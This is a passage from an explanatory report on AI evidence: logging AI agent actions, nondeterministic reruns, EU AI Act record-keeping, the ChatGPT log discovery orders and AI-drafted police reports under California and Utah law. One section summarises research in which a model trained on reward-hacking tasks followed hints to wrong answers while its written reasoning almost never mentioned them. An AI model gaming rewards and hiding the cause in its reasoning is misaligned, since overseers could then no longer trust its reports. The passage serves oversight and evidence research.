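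EU law already requires a qualified preservation service to be able to keep a signature trustworthy "beyond the technological validity period", and detailed rules summarised in *eIDAS* extend a similar duty to qualified archives that hold signed documents. Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep records for set periods but does not expressly require them to renew the signatures on those records.

A company whose logs carry older signatures should get post-quantum timestamps for those logs now, because it cannot know how soon quantum computers will be able to forge the signatures. The passenger's lawyer can also get a timestamp for the airline's log when a copy arrives, which would stop either side from quietly substituting a different version later.

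## What the log of an AI system has to contain

An investigator trying to work out why an AI system produced a particular output needs to know what the system received, which version was running, and what happened to the output afterwards. A court will learn little from the airline's log if the entry is only "agent cancelled 212 bookings, 14:02", even though hash chains and timestamps can protect the log for decades.

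### One agent, three steps

Suppose the stranded passenger writes to the airline's chat service half an hour after losing her ticket. An AI agent searches for seats, looks up the rebooking policy, and then refunds her money, although she wanted another flight. The table shows what a full log entry for this exchange could contain. A tool call is a request that the model sends to another program, and a token is a word or part of a word.

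| Field | Question it answers | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Which system produced the output? | Outside provider's model, version dated 15 January 2026 |
| System instructions | What had the airline told the agent to do? | Instruction file 12: "Help passengers affected by the storm. Follow the rebooking policy." |
| Input | What did the passenger ask? | 14:31:05, "You cancelled my 16:05. Can I get on the next flight?" |
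| Sampling settings | How much randomness did the airline allow? | Temperature 0, at most 800 tokens |
| Step 1: tool call and result | What did the agent find out? | 14:31:08, searched for seats; three free on the 18:20 |
| Step 2: document retrieved | What text did it have in front of it? | 14:31:12, rebooking policy, 2023 edition: "Cancelled tickets are refund only" |
| Step 3: tool call and result | What did it do? | 14:31:17, requested a refund of $240; payment system confirmed |
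| Raw output | What did the model write? | "There are three seats at 18:20, but our policy allows only a refund, so I have refunded $240." |
| Later edits | Did the text change before she saw it? | 14:31:20, messaging program shortened it to "We have refunded your ticket: $240." |
| Account responsible | On whose authority did the agent act? | Agent account 3, run by customer service |

Suppose that in 2025 the airline adopted a new policy of giving storm passengers the next free seat. The entry then points to an outdated document in the airline's own library. If the log left out the first step, the airline could say that the 18:20 was full, and if it left out the second, the airline could blame the model and the company that supplied it. The passenger could not have worked out from the message she received that the 18:20 had a free seat or that the document was outdated.

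Some of these fields are easy to lose. The expert in *Weber* could not remember his prompt, and an airline that saves only the chat transcript would lose almost everything except the input and the shortened message. Limited storage is a weak reason for leaving the other fields out, because the airline can keep each version of its instructions and policies once and put only the hash value of the relevant version in each entry.

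Even a full log entry needs to be checked against outside records, such as the passenger's bank statement to confirm the refund. The account field identifies a department's software, so any approval by a supervisor needs its own record.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* lists what AI logs typically record: inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper argues that this is too little where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from mistakes that nobody corrected. If the agent in the sample entry had tried to pass the request to a human colleague and nobody picked it up, the entry's ten rows would not necessarily show it.

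### Why a rerun may give a different answer

One way to check the entry is to give the same model the same input again. A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness, which the temperature setting controls. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so a second run should produce the same text as the first.

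A model given the same prompt at temperature zero often doesn't produce the same output each time. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported giving Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

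Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

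A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the software adds numbers, which can slightly change the results. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a slight change can determine which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at that moment.

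Thinking Machines solved this by rewriting the calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then came out identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds with an improved version, which is 62 percent longer than the ordinary software took. The developers of SGLang, another program for running models, built on this work and reported an average slowdown of about 34 percent. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), from a company that sells AI code editing, gives the same figure for full determinism.

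That tradeoff might be acceptable for a system that makes consequential decisions, but only whoever runs the server can install the fix, so an airline that rents a model over the internet can't. The fix also guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and software, so a company running its own model should log those too. If the temperature is above zero, the company also needs to log the seed, the number that starts the random choices.

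An investigator can learn a lot from reruns even when the wording varies. If the agent refunds the ticket in 990 of 1,000 reruns, the entry is plausible. If it doesn't refund the ticket in any of the 1,000, the true rate under those conditions is probably below 0.3 percent, and the court should ask whether something is missing from the log. But the investigator has to supply the recorded tool results instead of letting the agent search again, because the 18:20 has already left and a new search would find no seats on it.

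### When the provider retires the model

Reruns also require access to the model. The log needs the exact version, because a general product name may refer to a different version next month. Providers regularly withdraw old models, and once the logged version is withdrawn, the airline can test only its successor. If the successor rebooks the passenger correctly, that is weak evidence that the old version would have done so.

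A company that uses an open model can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and recording their hash value. A model the size of Qwen3-235B takes up about 470 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. That fits on an inexpensive drive, but running the model again requires expensive hardware.

Rerunning a closed model depends on its provider. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This makes a court-ordered rerun possible in principle but doesn't give litigants a right to one. A company that depends on a closed model should therefore test the version involved soon after a serious complaint, while it is still available, and save the results.

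### Whether written reasoning explains an action

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In the passenger's case, the model might write, "Seats are available. The policy says refund only. I should refund." Although this text resembles a record of motive made at the time, which courts value in human cases, it is useful as an explanation only if it is faithful, meaning it reflects what actually led to the answer.

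In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

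In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model on tasks where it could earn rewards by following hints to wrong answers. It learned to follow the hints in more than 99 percent of cases, but in most test settings its reasoning mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time. An agent that had learned to exploit a flaw in the airline's system could similarly produce reasoning that never mentions the flaw.

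Other measurements give much lower rates of unfaithfulness. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models ordinary questions without hints. They asked whether one thing was bigger, older or further south than another, then swapped the two and asked again. A model that answers yes both times has contradicted itself, often with a plausible argument for each answer. The researchers found patterns of this kind in 13 percent of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

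The same Claude model did badly in the first study and very well in the second because the studies looked for different things. The first looked for any failure to mention a known influence, which is closer to what a court wants to know, while the second looked only for reasoning that led to contradictory answers. But the hints in the first study were simple, and a model could use them without writing anything down. When a task is too hard to do without intermediate steps, the written steps probably reveal more. All these models are out of date, so the percentages should not be applied to a current system.

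A court should treat an AI system's written reasoning as output that the system produced before it acted. An airline that has this reasoning should keep it because it is a good source of leads. Some providers return only a summary of the reasoning, so the log should also record whether the text is the original or a summary.

Changing one field and running the agent again is a better test of cause. In the passenger's case, an investigator could replace the 2023 policy with the current one, keep everything else the same, and run the agent a few hundred times with each. If it nearly always refunds under the old policy and rebooks under the new one, the policy made the difference, whatever the agent wrote. This test is only possible if the log holds all the other fields.

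### Three logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the most prominent law that requires AI systems to keep logs. Its logging duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include those used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and those used as safety components in certain regulated products. The duties would probably not apply to the airline's customer service agent.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk AI system to be designed so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its sale, and monitoring how it operates in use.

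Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out. The sixth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them under their own sector's rules.

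None of this specifies which fields the log must contain. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, providers must decide what to record based on their risk assessment and the system's purpose. That flexibility is reasonable for a law that covers both exam-marking software and medical devices, but it lets the party that may later be at fault decide what evidence will exist. A provider that overlooks a risk will probably also fail to log the events that would reveal it. Article 12 also doesn't mention protecting the log against alteration.

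Both duties to keep logs are also limited to logs "under their control". If a recruitment firm rents a system that runs on the provider's servers, the provider may hold the model version and the raw outputs, while the firm holds the record of what its staff did with them. A rejected applicant might need both, so the firm's contract should give the firm access to the provider's records.

### The fuller list for remote biometric identification

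Article 12 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face from a street camera in a police database. The log must record at least:

- when each use of the system started and ended;
- the reference database that the system searched;
- the input data for which the search led to a match;
- the people who verified the result.

This list would have helped someone like the St. Louis man whom police jailed after a false match. His lawyer could have learned which photograph the officers used and which database they searched, and could have questioned the people who checked the result.

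The minimum list has a serious gap: it requires the log to record the input only for searches that produced a match. Suppose an officer runs nine blurred images of a robber without success and gets a name from the tenth. The log must show ten uses but only one image. The nine failures matter to the defence because each extra attempt is another chance for a false match. Article 26 separately requires police to document each use in the case file when they search recorded footage, but it doesn't say they must keep the image. The list also omits the model version and the similarity score, and without the score an expert can't say how close the match was.

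### When the duties begin

The logging duties for systems used in areas such as recruitment and policing were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of the three logging provisions.

| High-risk system | Logging duties begin |
|---|---|
| Used in a listed area, such as recruitment, credit or policing | 2 December 2027 |
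| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| On the market before the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly afterwards |
| On the market before the relevant date and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A police force that buys a face-recognition system today could therefore use it until August 2030 without having to meet Article 12. A private employer with an older recruitment system may never have to meet it, as long as the design stays largely the same. Courts will be deciding disputes about unlogged systems well into the 2030s.

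### The standards that would fill in the details

Two technical standards are meant to turn Article 12 into practical requirements. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers the logging of AI systems in general. A European standard, EN 18229-1, would connect logging to the Act. Once the EU has listed a European standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the Act.

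The draft international standard from ISO/IEC (2025) sorts the events that should trigger a log entry into three groups. The first comes from ordinary operation, including software errors, unusual inputs, users' requests and their outcomes. The second comes from automated monitoring, for example when a program detects bias or finds that a model's behaviour has drifted. The third comes from human oversight. The draft also distinguishes required from recommended information and has rules for giving outsiders access.

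It is important to log requests and outcomes, because a log of anomalies alone would have missed the passenger's refund, which caused no error and looked like thousands of others. According to the draft's introduction, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". This is a good reason to record routine actions fully at first and cut back once experience shows which fields nobody uses.

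Neither standard was complete in mid-2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that the international standard had just reached its final draft and that the European one had entered its public comment stage. That stage ran from 28 May to 27 July, according to the Serbian standards body's page *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2026). DIN's project page for the German edition, *Artificial intelligence*, now refers to ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests that the international version is finished or nearly so, but it still labels the European adoption a final draft. Companies have until December 2027, so the delay does little harm yet, but anyone designing a log now has to work from drafts.

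### How long to keep the entries

A log kept for only six months may be gone before a lawsuit begins. The Montreal Convention, which governs most international flights, gives passengers two years to sue over delays. An airline that deleted its log entries after six months could lawfully have none left when a passenger sued. Keeping logs longer would help claimants, but it would also create a large store of private conversations that thieves, employees and opposing lawyers could read.

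This conflict came before a federal court in New York when newspapers suing OpenAI over the use of their articles sought ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their work. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant output, so users could no longer count on deleted conversations being erased. The programmer Simon Willison explained in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered temporary chats. It also covered output for paying business developers, which OpenAI normally kept for 30 days.

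District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using the model to infringe copyright. If he was right, the chats that users didn't delete would have underrepresented the infringement. But people also delete chats about their health or their marriage, and the order covered those chats too. OpenAI was no longer required to keep every new conversation after that September.

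The next dispute was over handing the logs to the newspapers. OpenAI held tens of billions of them, and in November Wang ordered it to produce a sample of 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the company had drawn the sample at random from logs dated December 2022 to November 2024, leaving out its business and education customers. OpenAI offered instead to search for conversations involving the plaintiffs' work. Wang rejected this, and in January 2026 Stein agreed with her, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

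Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards that satisfied Wang: the smaller number of logs, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties may use the material. It also notes that logs without any of the newspapers' content could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use. This is a strong reason for a random sample, because a search for infringing conversations would find examples without showing how common they are.

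In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two further collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, after removing identifying details (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) quotes the order). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. Logs made after the filter was introduced can't show how the system behaved without it, so an AI company should log the version of its filters along with the version of its model.

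On 9 July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had made billions of conversations unsearchable by deleting or compressing them. This is one side's account, but it identifies a real weakness in any duty merely to keep logs, since a company can comply by storing them in a form that nobody can use. The American rule for securities brokers is better here because it requires firms to produce records immediately.

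The safeguards in the newspapers' case would not work for the stranded passenger. A sample of 20 million from 20 billion conversations has one chance in a thousand of including hers, and even if it did, she could not recognise it without names and booking codes. Random samples can show how often a system does something, but a person who wants to know what it did to her needs one complete entry with her name on it.

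That suggests keeping different records for different lengths of time. An airline could delete ordinary conversations after a few months, but when its AI agent cancels a ticket, moves money or refuses a request, keep the full entry until the deadline for suing has passed. If someone complains, the airline should stop deleting any entries the complaint concerns. Similarly, the 2026 amendments to the AI Act allow the AI Office, the Act's central enforcement body, to order companies it directly supervises to retain data it needs for an investigation.

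The airline could also delete a passenger's message but keep its hash. If she saved a copy, she could later prove that it matched the hash. However, a plain hash is poor protection for short personal data. A six-character booking code made of letters and digits has about 2.2 billion possible values, and an ordinary graphics card can hash all of them in seconds and find the one that matches. To prevent this, the airline should add a long random number to the message before hashing it, give the passenger that number with her copy, and delete its own copy of the number.

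## Disclosing AI's part in a record that a person signs

AI-drafted text often leaves the system that produced it and becomes a person's signed account of what happened. Police reports are the clearest example. Prosecutors use them to decide whom to charge, and judges use them to decide whom to release before trial, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025). Companies sell software that drafts these reports, two American states have passed laws about it, and a court in Arizona has started to question the results.

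### How Draft One writes a report

Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, sells a program called Draft One. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process:

1. When an officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. The officer can request a draft about five minutes later.
2. The officer selects one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length of between about 200 and 800 words.
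3. The program suggests details that may be missing, and the officer can type or dictate them.
4. A language model turns the transcript and these details into a narrative, with bracketed gaps where information is missing.
5. The officer edits the narrative, types their name under a statement of responsibility, and submits the report or pastes it into the department's own records system.

Draft One uses only the camera's audio, so a driver's swaying will not appear in the draft unless someone mentioned it aloud or the officer adds it. Axon therefore encourages officers to describe what they see while the camera is running.

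The software writes the draft in the first person by default, so an officer may read "I saw" before writing anything. In the standard statement, the officer then affirms that the report is "an accurate representation of my recollection", although the software worked mainly from a transcript. David Ferguson, who heads an association of Utah defence lawyers, told the Park Record (*Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software*, 2025) that reading a draft could change an officer's memory, as comparing notes with another witness can. The officer might then sincerely testify to something that came from the software.

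The signature requirement also has a gap, because an officer who pastes the text into another system can copy it 250 characters at a time and has to sign only after copying half the draft. The officer could therefore put 1,250 characters of a 2,500-character draft into a police report without signing anything in Draft One.

### What Axon kept and threw away

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, investigated Draft One in 2025 by requesting records from police departments. It found that the program saved neither the first draft nor any later version, so once an officer had pasted the text elsewhere and closed the window, nobody could tell which words the software had written. An Axon product manager had told potential customers that this was "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

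Police have long saved only the final, approved report, as Axon replied in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, and nobody expects an officer with a word processor to keep every draft. But the officer wrote all the words in those drafts, while a Draft One report also includes text from an AI that was not at the scene and cannot testify.

EFF also complained that departments could not export a list of the officers who used the program. This complaint may have been out of date, because Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2025), dated two months before the investigation, already included instructions for creating usage reports. But police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list their AI-drafted reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, could search for "Draft One" because it required a disclosure in every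 AI-drafted report. It found more than 3,000 from about four months.

In December 2025, Axon introduced a way to keep the original draft. The table shows what an American police department can now expect to have when a case goes to court.

| Material | What survives |
|---|---|
| Body-camera recording | Kept for as long as the department's evidence policy requires |
| Details the officer typed or dictated for the draft | Not saved; the audit trail shows only that the officer supplied some |
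| First AI draft | Saved only if the department turns this setting on |
| The officer's edits, one by one | Not saved |
| Statement of responsibility | Its full text and the act of signing appear in the audit trail |
| Signed report | Kept in the department's records |

Departments can block Draft One for certain incidents, and by default it is blocked for felonies and for any case with an arrest. If an officer is blocked and then changes the incident description to get a draft, the audit trail records both attempts.

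According to Axon's guide, the new setting supports legislation requiring police to keep original drafts. The company could have stored drafts all along but chose not to, likely because its customers are police departments, which may prefer to have less to hand over. Defendants would benefit most from saved drafts, but they don't buy the software. Competition between vendors is therefore unlikely to produce good records unless a law or a court requires them.

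### Errors and time saved

In December 2025, a police sergeant in Heber City, Utah, told FOX 13 News (*How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*) that an AI-written report had described an officer turning into a frog. The software had picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. The story spread widely after Axios repeated it in January 2026 in *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog*.

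The details are doubtful. According to the Park Record, the city's police chief had told a similar story in late October, about a week before the department began testing Draft One. In his version, the report came from his son-in-law's department in West Jordan, and the film was from the *Harry Potter* series. There may have been two incidents, or one that changed in the retelling. Heber City was also testing a rival program, Code Four, and FOX 13 News does not make clear which program wrote the report. A saved draft would resolve most of these questions.

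Plausible errors are more dangerous than absurd ones like the frog, which no court would believe. In 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, received a report that was "otherwise excellent" but mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene, according to a memo that GeekWire obtained. The prosecutors told local police they would not accept any AI-assisted narratives.

Police departments accept these risks because they expect to save time. Vendors have claimed savings of 80 to 90 percent, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. The Heber City sergeant estimated that he saved six to eight hours a week, and a colleague described finishing a report in eight minutes that would have taken an hour.

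The best evidence is a randomised trial by Ian Adams and colleagues (2024), which detected no difference in the time officers spent on reports. It was the only randomised trial that the California committee could find in July 2025. Programs newer than the 2024 software it tested may do better, but the officers' more encouraging estimates come from the first weeks of free trials. Careful checking also takes up some of the time that drafting saves. The sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, tested Draft One with a setting that plants obvious errors in each draft, which officers must remove before continuing. The office considered the setting essential but found the time savings less impressive with it on, and did not buy the program.

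There is less evidence about quality. One Heber City sergeant thought the drafts contained more detail than he would have written. The extra detail is useful if it is correct, but it also means an officer signs for things they might not have remembered. Axon reported that its own studies found no statistically significant difference between races in the completeness, consistency or word choice of drafts. A non-significant result can mean that a study was too small, and the Park Record could not find the fuller account that Axon had promised.

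### California's four requirements

California's SB 524, sponsored by the California Public Defenders Association, took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 13663 of the state's Penal Code. In a state Senate press release, the association's director, Kate Chatfield, argued that police narratives too often become "the default truth" despite errors or biases.

The section requires every police agency to have a policy on reports written wholly or partly with AI. Each report must name the AI programs used and carry a prominent notice, in fixed wording, that AI wrote it "either fully or in part". The notice can go on every page or in the body of the text. An earlier version of the bill allowed it only on every page, and the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department still tells its staff to put it there in *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

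The officer who prepared the report must also sign it, on paper or electronically, to verify that they reviewed it and that its facts are true and correct. Proving that the officer actually reviewed it is a separate problem.

The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The statute defines the first draft as the initial narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". The agency must also keep, for the same period, an audit trail that identifies both the person who used AI to create the report and any video or audio used to create it.

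An AI draft does not count as the officer's statement. If a draft reads "he pushed her" and the officer corrects it to "he brushed past her", a defence lawyer cannot present the draft as an earlier, contradictory statement by the officer. That is fair, because the officer never adopted those words. The lawyer can presumably still ask why the officer made the change.

Summaries of the law disagree about how much police must keep. LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports*, a law firm's note, says that agencies must retain all drafts and that the audit trail must identify anyone who made edits, but the enacted text requires neither. An April 2025 version of the bill, available from the California Legislature, did require agencies to keep every draft, so LCW probably relied on outdated wording. The final law also requires the police agency to keep the audit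 trail, whereas LCW, like earlier versions of the bill, assigns that duty to the software.

The difference matters if a supervisor edits the report. The agency could comply with the enacted text and still have no record that the supervisor, not the officer, changed "brushed past" to "pushed".

The law has other gaps. Its definition of AI covers programs that draft reports from camera footage or an officer's dictation, but it may not cover an ordinary chatbot that an officer asks to write a report from typed notes. The section also sets no penalty and doesn't specify how a judge should treat a report that breaks the rules.

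When the governor signed the bill, EFF pointed out that Draft One could not comply as it then worked. The new setting solves most of that problem, but it is off by default and only helps departments that configure it correctly. In departments that use Axon's evidence system, drafts can also be deleted along with the related footage, which would break California law if the department kept the official report longer than the footage. Axon tells these departments to keep the drafts indefinitely.

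Utah's law, SB 180, passed first. According to EFF's summary, it requires a disclaimer that a report contains AI-generated content, and a certification by the officer that they checked the report for accuracy. It resembles the first half of California's law. A defence lawyer in Utah can learn that AI helped to write a report, but the law gives them no right to find out what the AI wrote.

### Two rulings in Maricopa County

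On 29 October 2026 an Arizona state trooper arrested a man for drunk driving in Phoenix. The trooper reported that the man had driven at over 100 miles per hour, smelled of alcohol, had open containers in the car, and showed all six signs of intoxication in roadside tests. The trooper's statement ended with a disclosure that Truleo, a competitor of Draft One, had helped generate it. Henderson (2026), in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, quotes the rest of the disclosure, which states that the content reflected the officer's "own observations and recollections" and that all facts were "based solely on the officer's account".

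At the man's first hearing, Commissioner Daniel Fenzel of the Maricopa County Superior Court had to decide whether there was probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the man had committed the crime. Fenzel said he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written some or all of the factual allegations. He therefore could not find probable cause "at this time" and released the man.

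ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026) reports that Fenzel expressly left the prosecution free to continue. He did not dismiss the case or rule the report inadmissible. The suspect then missed his next court date, on 12 November.

The second ruling concerned a woman arrested on 12 November in Gilbert, a town near Phoenix, after a family disturbance in which she had allegedly held a knife in front of a relative. The officer had used Draft One and included Axon's standard statement. Fenzel found no probable cause for the felony charge of aggravated assault, but he based this on the facts rather than the use of the software. According to his order, as reported in Focal News' *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026), the narrative described no specific threats and no movement towards the relative. He found probable cause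 for two lesser charges. He added that the evidence had limited weight because he had little information about "the extent of usage and contribution" of AI.

So AI use led to one refusal and, in the other case, reduced the weight of a report that Fenzel still accepted in part. In both cases he complained that the disclosure did not describe what the software had contributed.

Between the two rulings, on 10 November, the county prosecutor's office e-mailed police agencies a suggested disclosure. Reporters at the television station ABC15 obtained the e-mail (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*). The office admitted that it did not know exactly what judges wanted. Under its suggested wording, the officer would state that AI was used "solely as an administrative writing aid" for grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity. The officer would also state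 that all the facts came from their own investigation, that AI did not independently establish facts or determine probable cause, and that they take full responsibility for the report.

This wording could make matters worse. It suits an officer who wrote a report and then used software to correct the grammar, but Draft One produces the whole first version from a transcript and selects which parts of a long recording to include. An officer who used it that way and signed the prosecutors' statement would give the court an inaccurate description, which a defence lawyer could use to attack an otherwise truthful report. A standard paragraph also cannot answer Fenzel's question, because how much AI contributes differs from one report to the next.

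### Cross-examining with a label or a draft

Suppose a driver is on trial for drunk driving and disputes four sentences in the officer's signed report. The defence lawyer has the first AI draft and the audio recording.

| Signed report | First AI draft | Recording | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He admitted he had been drinking." | Same | Driver murmurs "yeah" while the officer is still talking | Software misread the "yeah" and the officer left it in |
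| "He swerved repeatedly." | "He drifted once." | Officer says, "He drifted once." | Officer made it stronger |
| "His eyes were red." | Absent | Not mentioned | Officer added it while editing |
| "I smelled alcohol." | Same | Not mentioned | Officer supplied it for the draft, or software invented it |

If the lawyer has only a label saying that AI helped write the report, they can ask the officer which sentences the software wrote. The officer may not remember, since the trial could be a year later. The lawyer can then tell the jury that a computer wrote an unknown part of the report, which casts the same doubt on true sentences as on false ones.

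With the label and the recording, the lawyer can show that the first two sentences are wrong, but not who made the errors, so the officer could blame the software for both. The draft shows that the software made the first error and the officer made the second. Without it, the lawyer couldn't distinguish the officer's carelessness in the first sentence from exaggeration in the second, which are very different faults in a witness.

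The draft can also help the officer. If the jury suspects that the officer made up the driver's confession, the draft shows that the mistake began with the software. Axon discards the drafts to spare its customers problems with disclosure, but this leaves even honest officers without that evidence. In Palm Beach County, defence lawyers are using the lack of such records to challenge the credibility of officers' testimony, according to Criminal Legal News' *How AI Integration Used by Law Enforcement Fails the Public*.

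The fourth sentence shows a remaining gap in California's law. A microphone cannot detect a smell, so the sentence is the officer's own evidence only if the officer typed "smelled alcohol" when the program asked for more details. Otherwise the software made it up, perhaps because reports of drunk driving usually mention a smell. Draft One does not save what the officer typed or dictated at that stage, and the California statute does not require it to, although these are the only words in the process that certainly came from the witness. Police departments should insist on keeping them. It would be better still if officers recorded a short account of their own before seeing any draft, which would also reduce the risk to their memory.

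Drafts would take little space to store. A 400-word draft takes up about 2,400 bytes, so a million of them would fit in 2.4 gigabytes, less than many hours of body-camera video. The main burden would be the time lawyers spend comparing versions. Ferguson expects defence lawyers to have to check more footage anyway, since he thinks it would be unethical to take an AI-drafted report at face value, and they could at least use a draft to see where to look.

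A label is still useful because a defence lawyer who does not know that AI was involved will not ask for the draft. It also lets a department find all its AI-drafted reports if the software turns out to have a fault, as Palm Beach County's keyword search showed.

### Whether honesty is penalised

Disclosure may lead courts to distrust accurate records. The Phoenix case is the closest available example. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the trooper's observations were wrong, and a trooper who had used the same software without disclosing it would very probably have got the finding of probable cause. If courts kept treating disclosure this way, officers would learn not to disclose their use of AI.

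Two rulings by one commissioner cannot show how often this happens, and the Gilbert case is partly a counterexample, since Fenzel accepted the lesser charges despite the disclosure. The setting also matters, because the court relies mainly on the written statement at a first hearing, whereas the officer can explain at trial what the software did.

This risk is a reason to make disclosures more specific rather than drop them. A commissioner could make much better use of a statement such as "Draft One wrote the first version from my body-camera audio; I added the paragraph on the roadside tests; the first version is attached". A legal duty to disclose also helps, because a legally required label is less likely to look like an admission that something is wrong. But the duty protects honest officers only if somebody checks the audit trail for reports missing a required label.

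### Affidavits and witness statements

Some courts bar generative AI from writing a witness's evidence. Since February 2025, Practice Note SC Gen 23 of the Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, has forbidden its use to produce the content of witness statements and affidavits (written statements made under oath). The rule also forbids using it to rephrase or strengthen what a witness has said, and each document must disclose that AI was not used in these ways. Tools that only transcribe speech or correct spelling and grammar are allowed. Under such a rule, a witness could use Draft One's transcript but probably not its narrative.

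The civil courts of England and Wales have older rules that deal with the same danger in lawyers' drafting. Practice Direction 32 requires a witness statement to be in the witness's own words if practicable, and to describe how it was prepared, for example by telephone or through an interpreter. An honest description would have to mention an AI draft. In the business courts, Practice Direction 57AC also requires a list of the documents that a witness was shown while preparing a trial statement, which might include the draft. In 2025 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, set up a working group to consider whether the use of AI in court documents needs its own rules.

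| | Can AI write the narrative? | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| California police reports | Yes | That AI was used, and which program; the agency keeps the first draft |
| Utah police reports | Yes | That AI was used |
| New South Wales affidavits and witness statements | No | A declaration that AI was not used |
| English civil witness statements | Only if the result is still in the witness's own words, where practicable | How the statement was prepared |

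The ban in New South Wales protects a witness's own account better than any label. But a false declaration is hard to expose, because somebody who secretly used a chatbot has no reason to keep the draft. A ban also removes help from witnesses who write badly or in a second language. They can still dictate to transcription software or ask a lawyer, but a lawyer's rewording can distort evidence just as much as a chatbot's can.

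The English duty to describe the process seems the best model for disclosure, if courts apply it to software as well as interpreters. The witness has to explain what happened rather than choose between "AI" and "no AI", and that explanation would have given Fenzel the kind of information he lacked. The duty would work better alongside California's duty to keep the first draft, because the other side could then check the explanation against that draft.

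## Proving that people oversaw an AI system

A defence lawyer can question an officer about an AI-drafted police report because the officer was at the scene. But an official who approves an AI system's recommendation may remember nothing about it a year later, and the log may hold only a name, a time and the word "approved". That entry shows that someone using the official's account pressed a button, but not whether that person studied the file or even opened it.

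### Claims refused in 1.2 seconds

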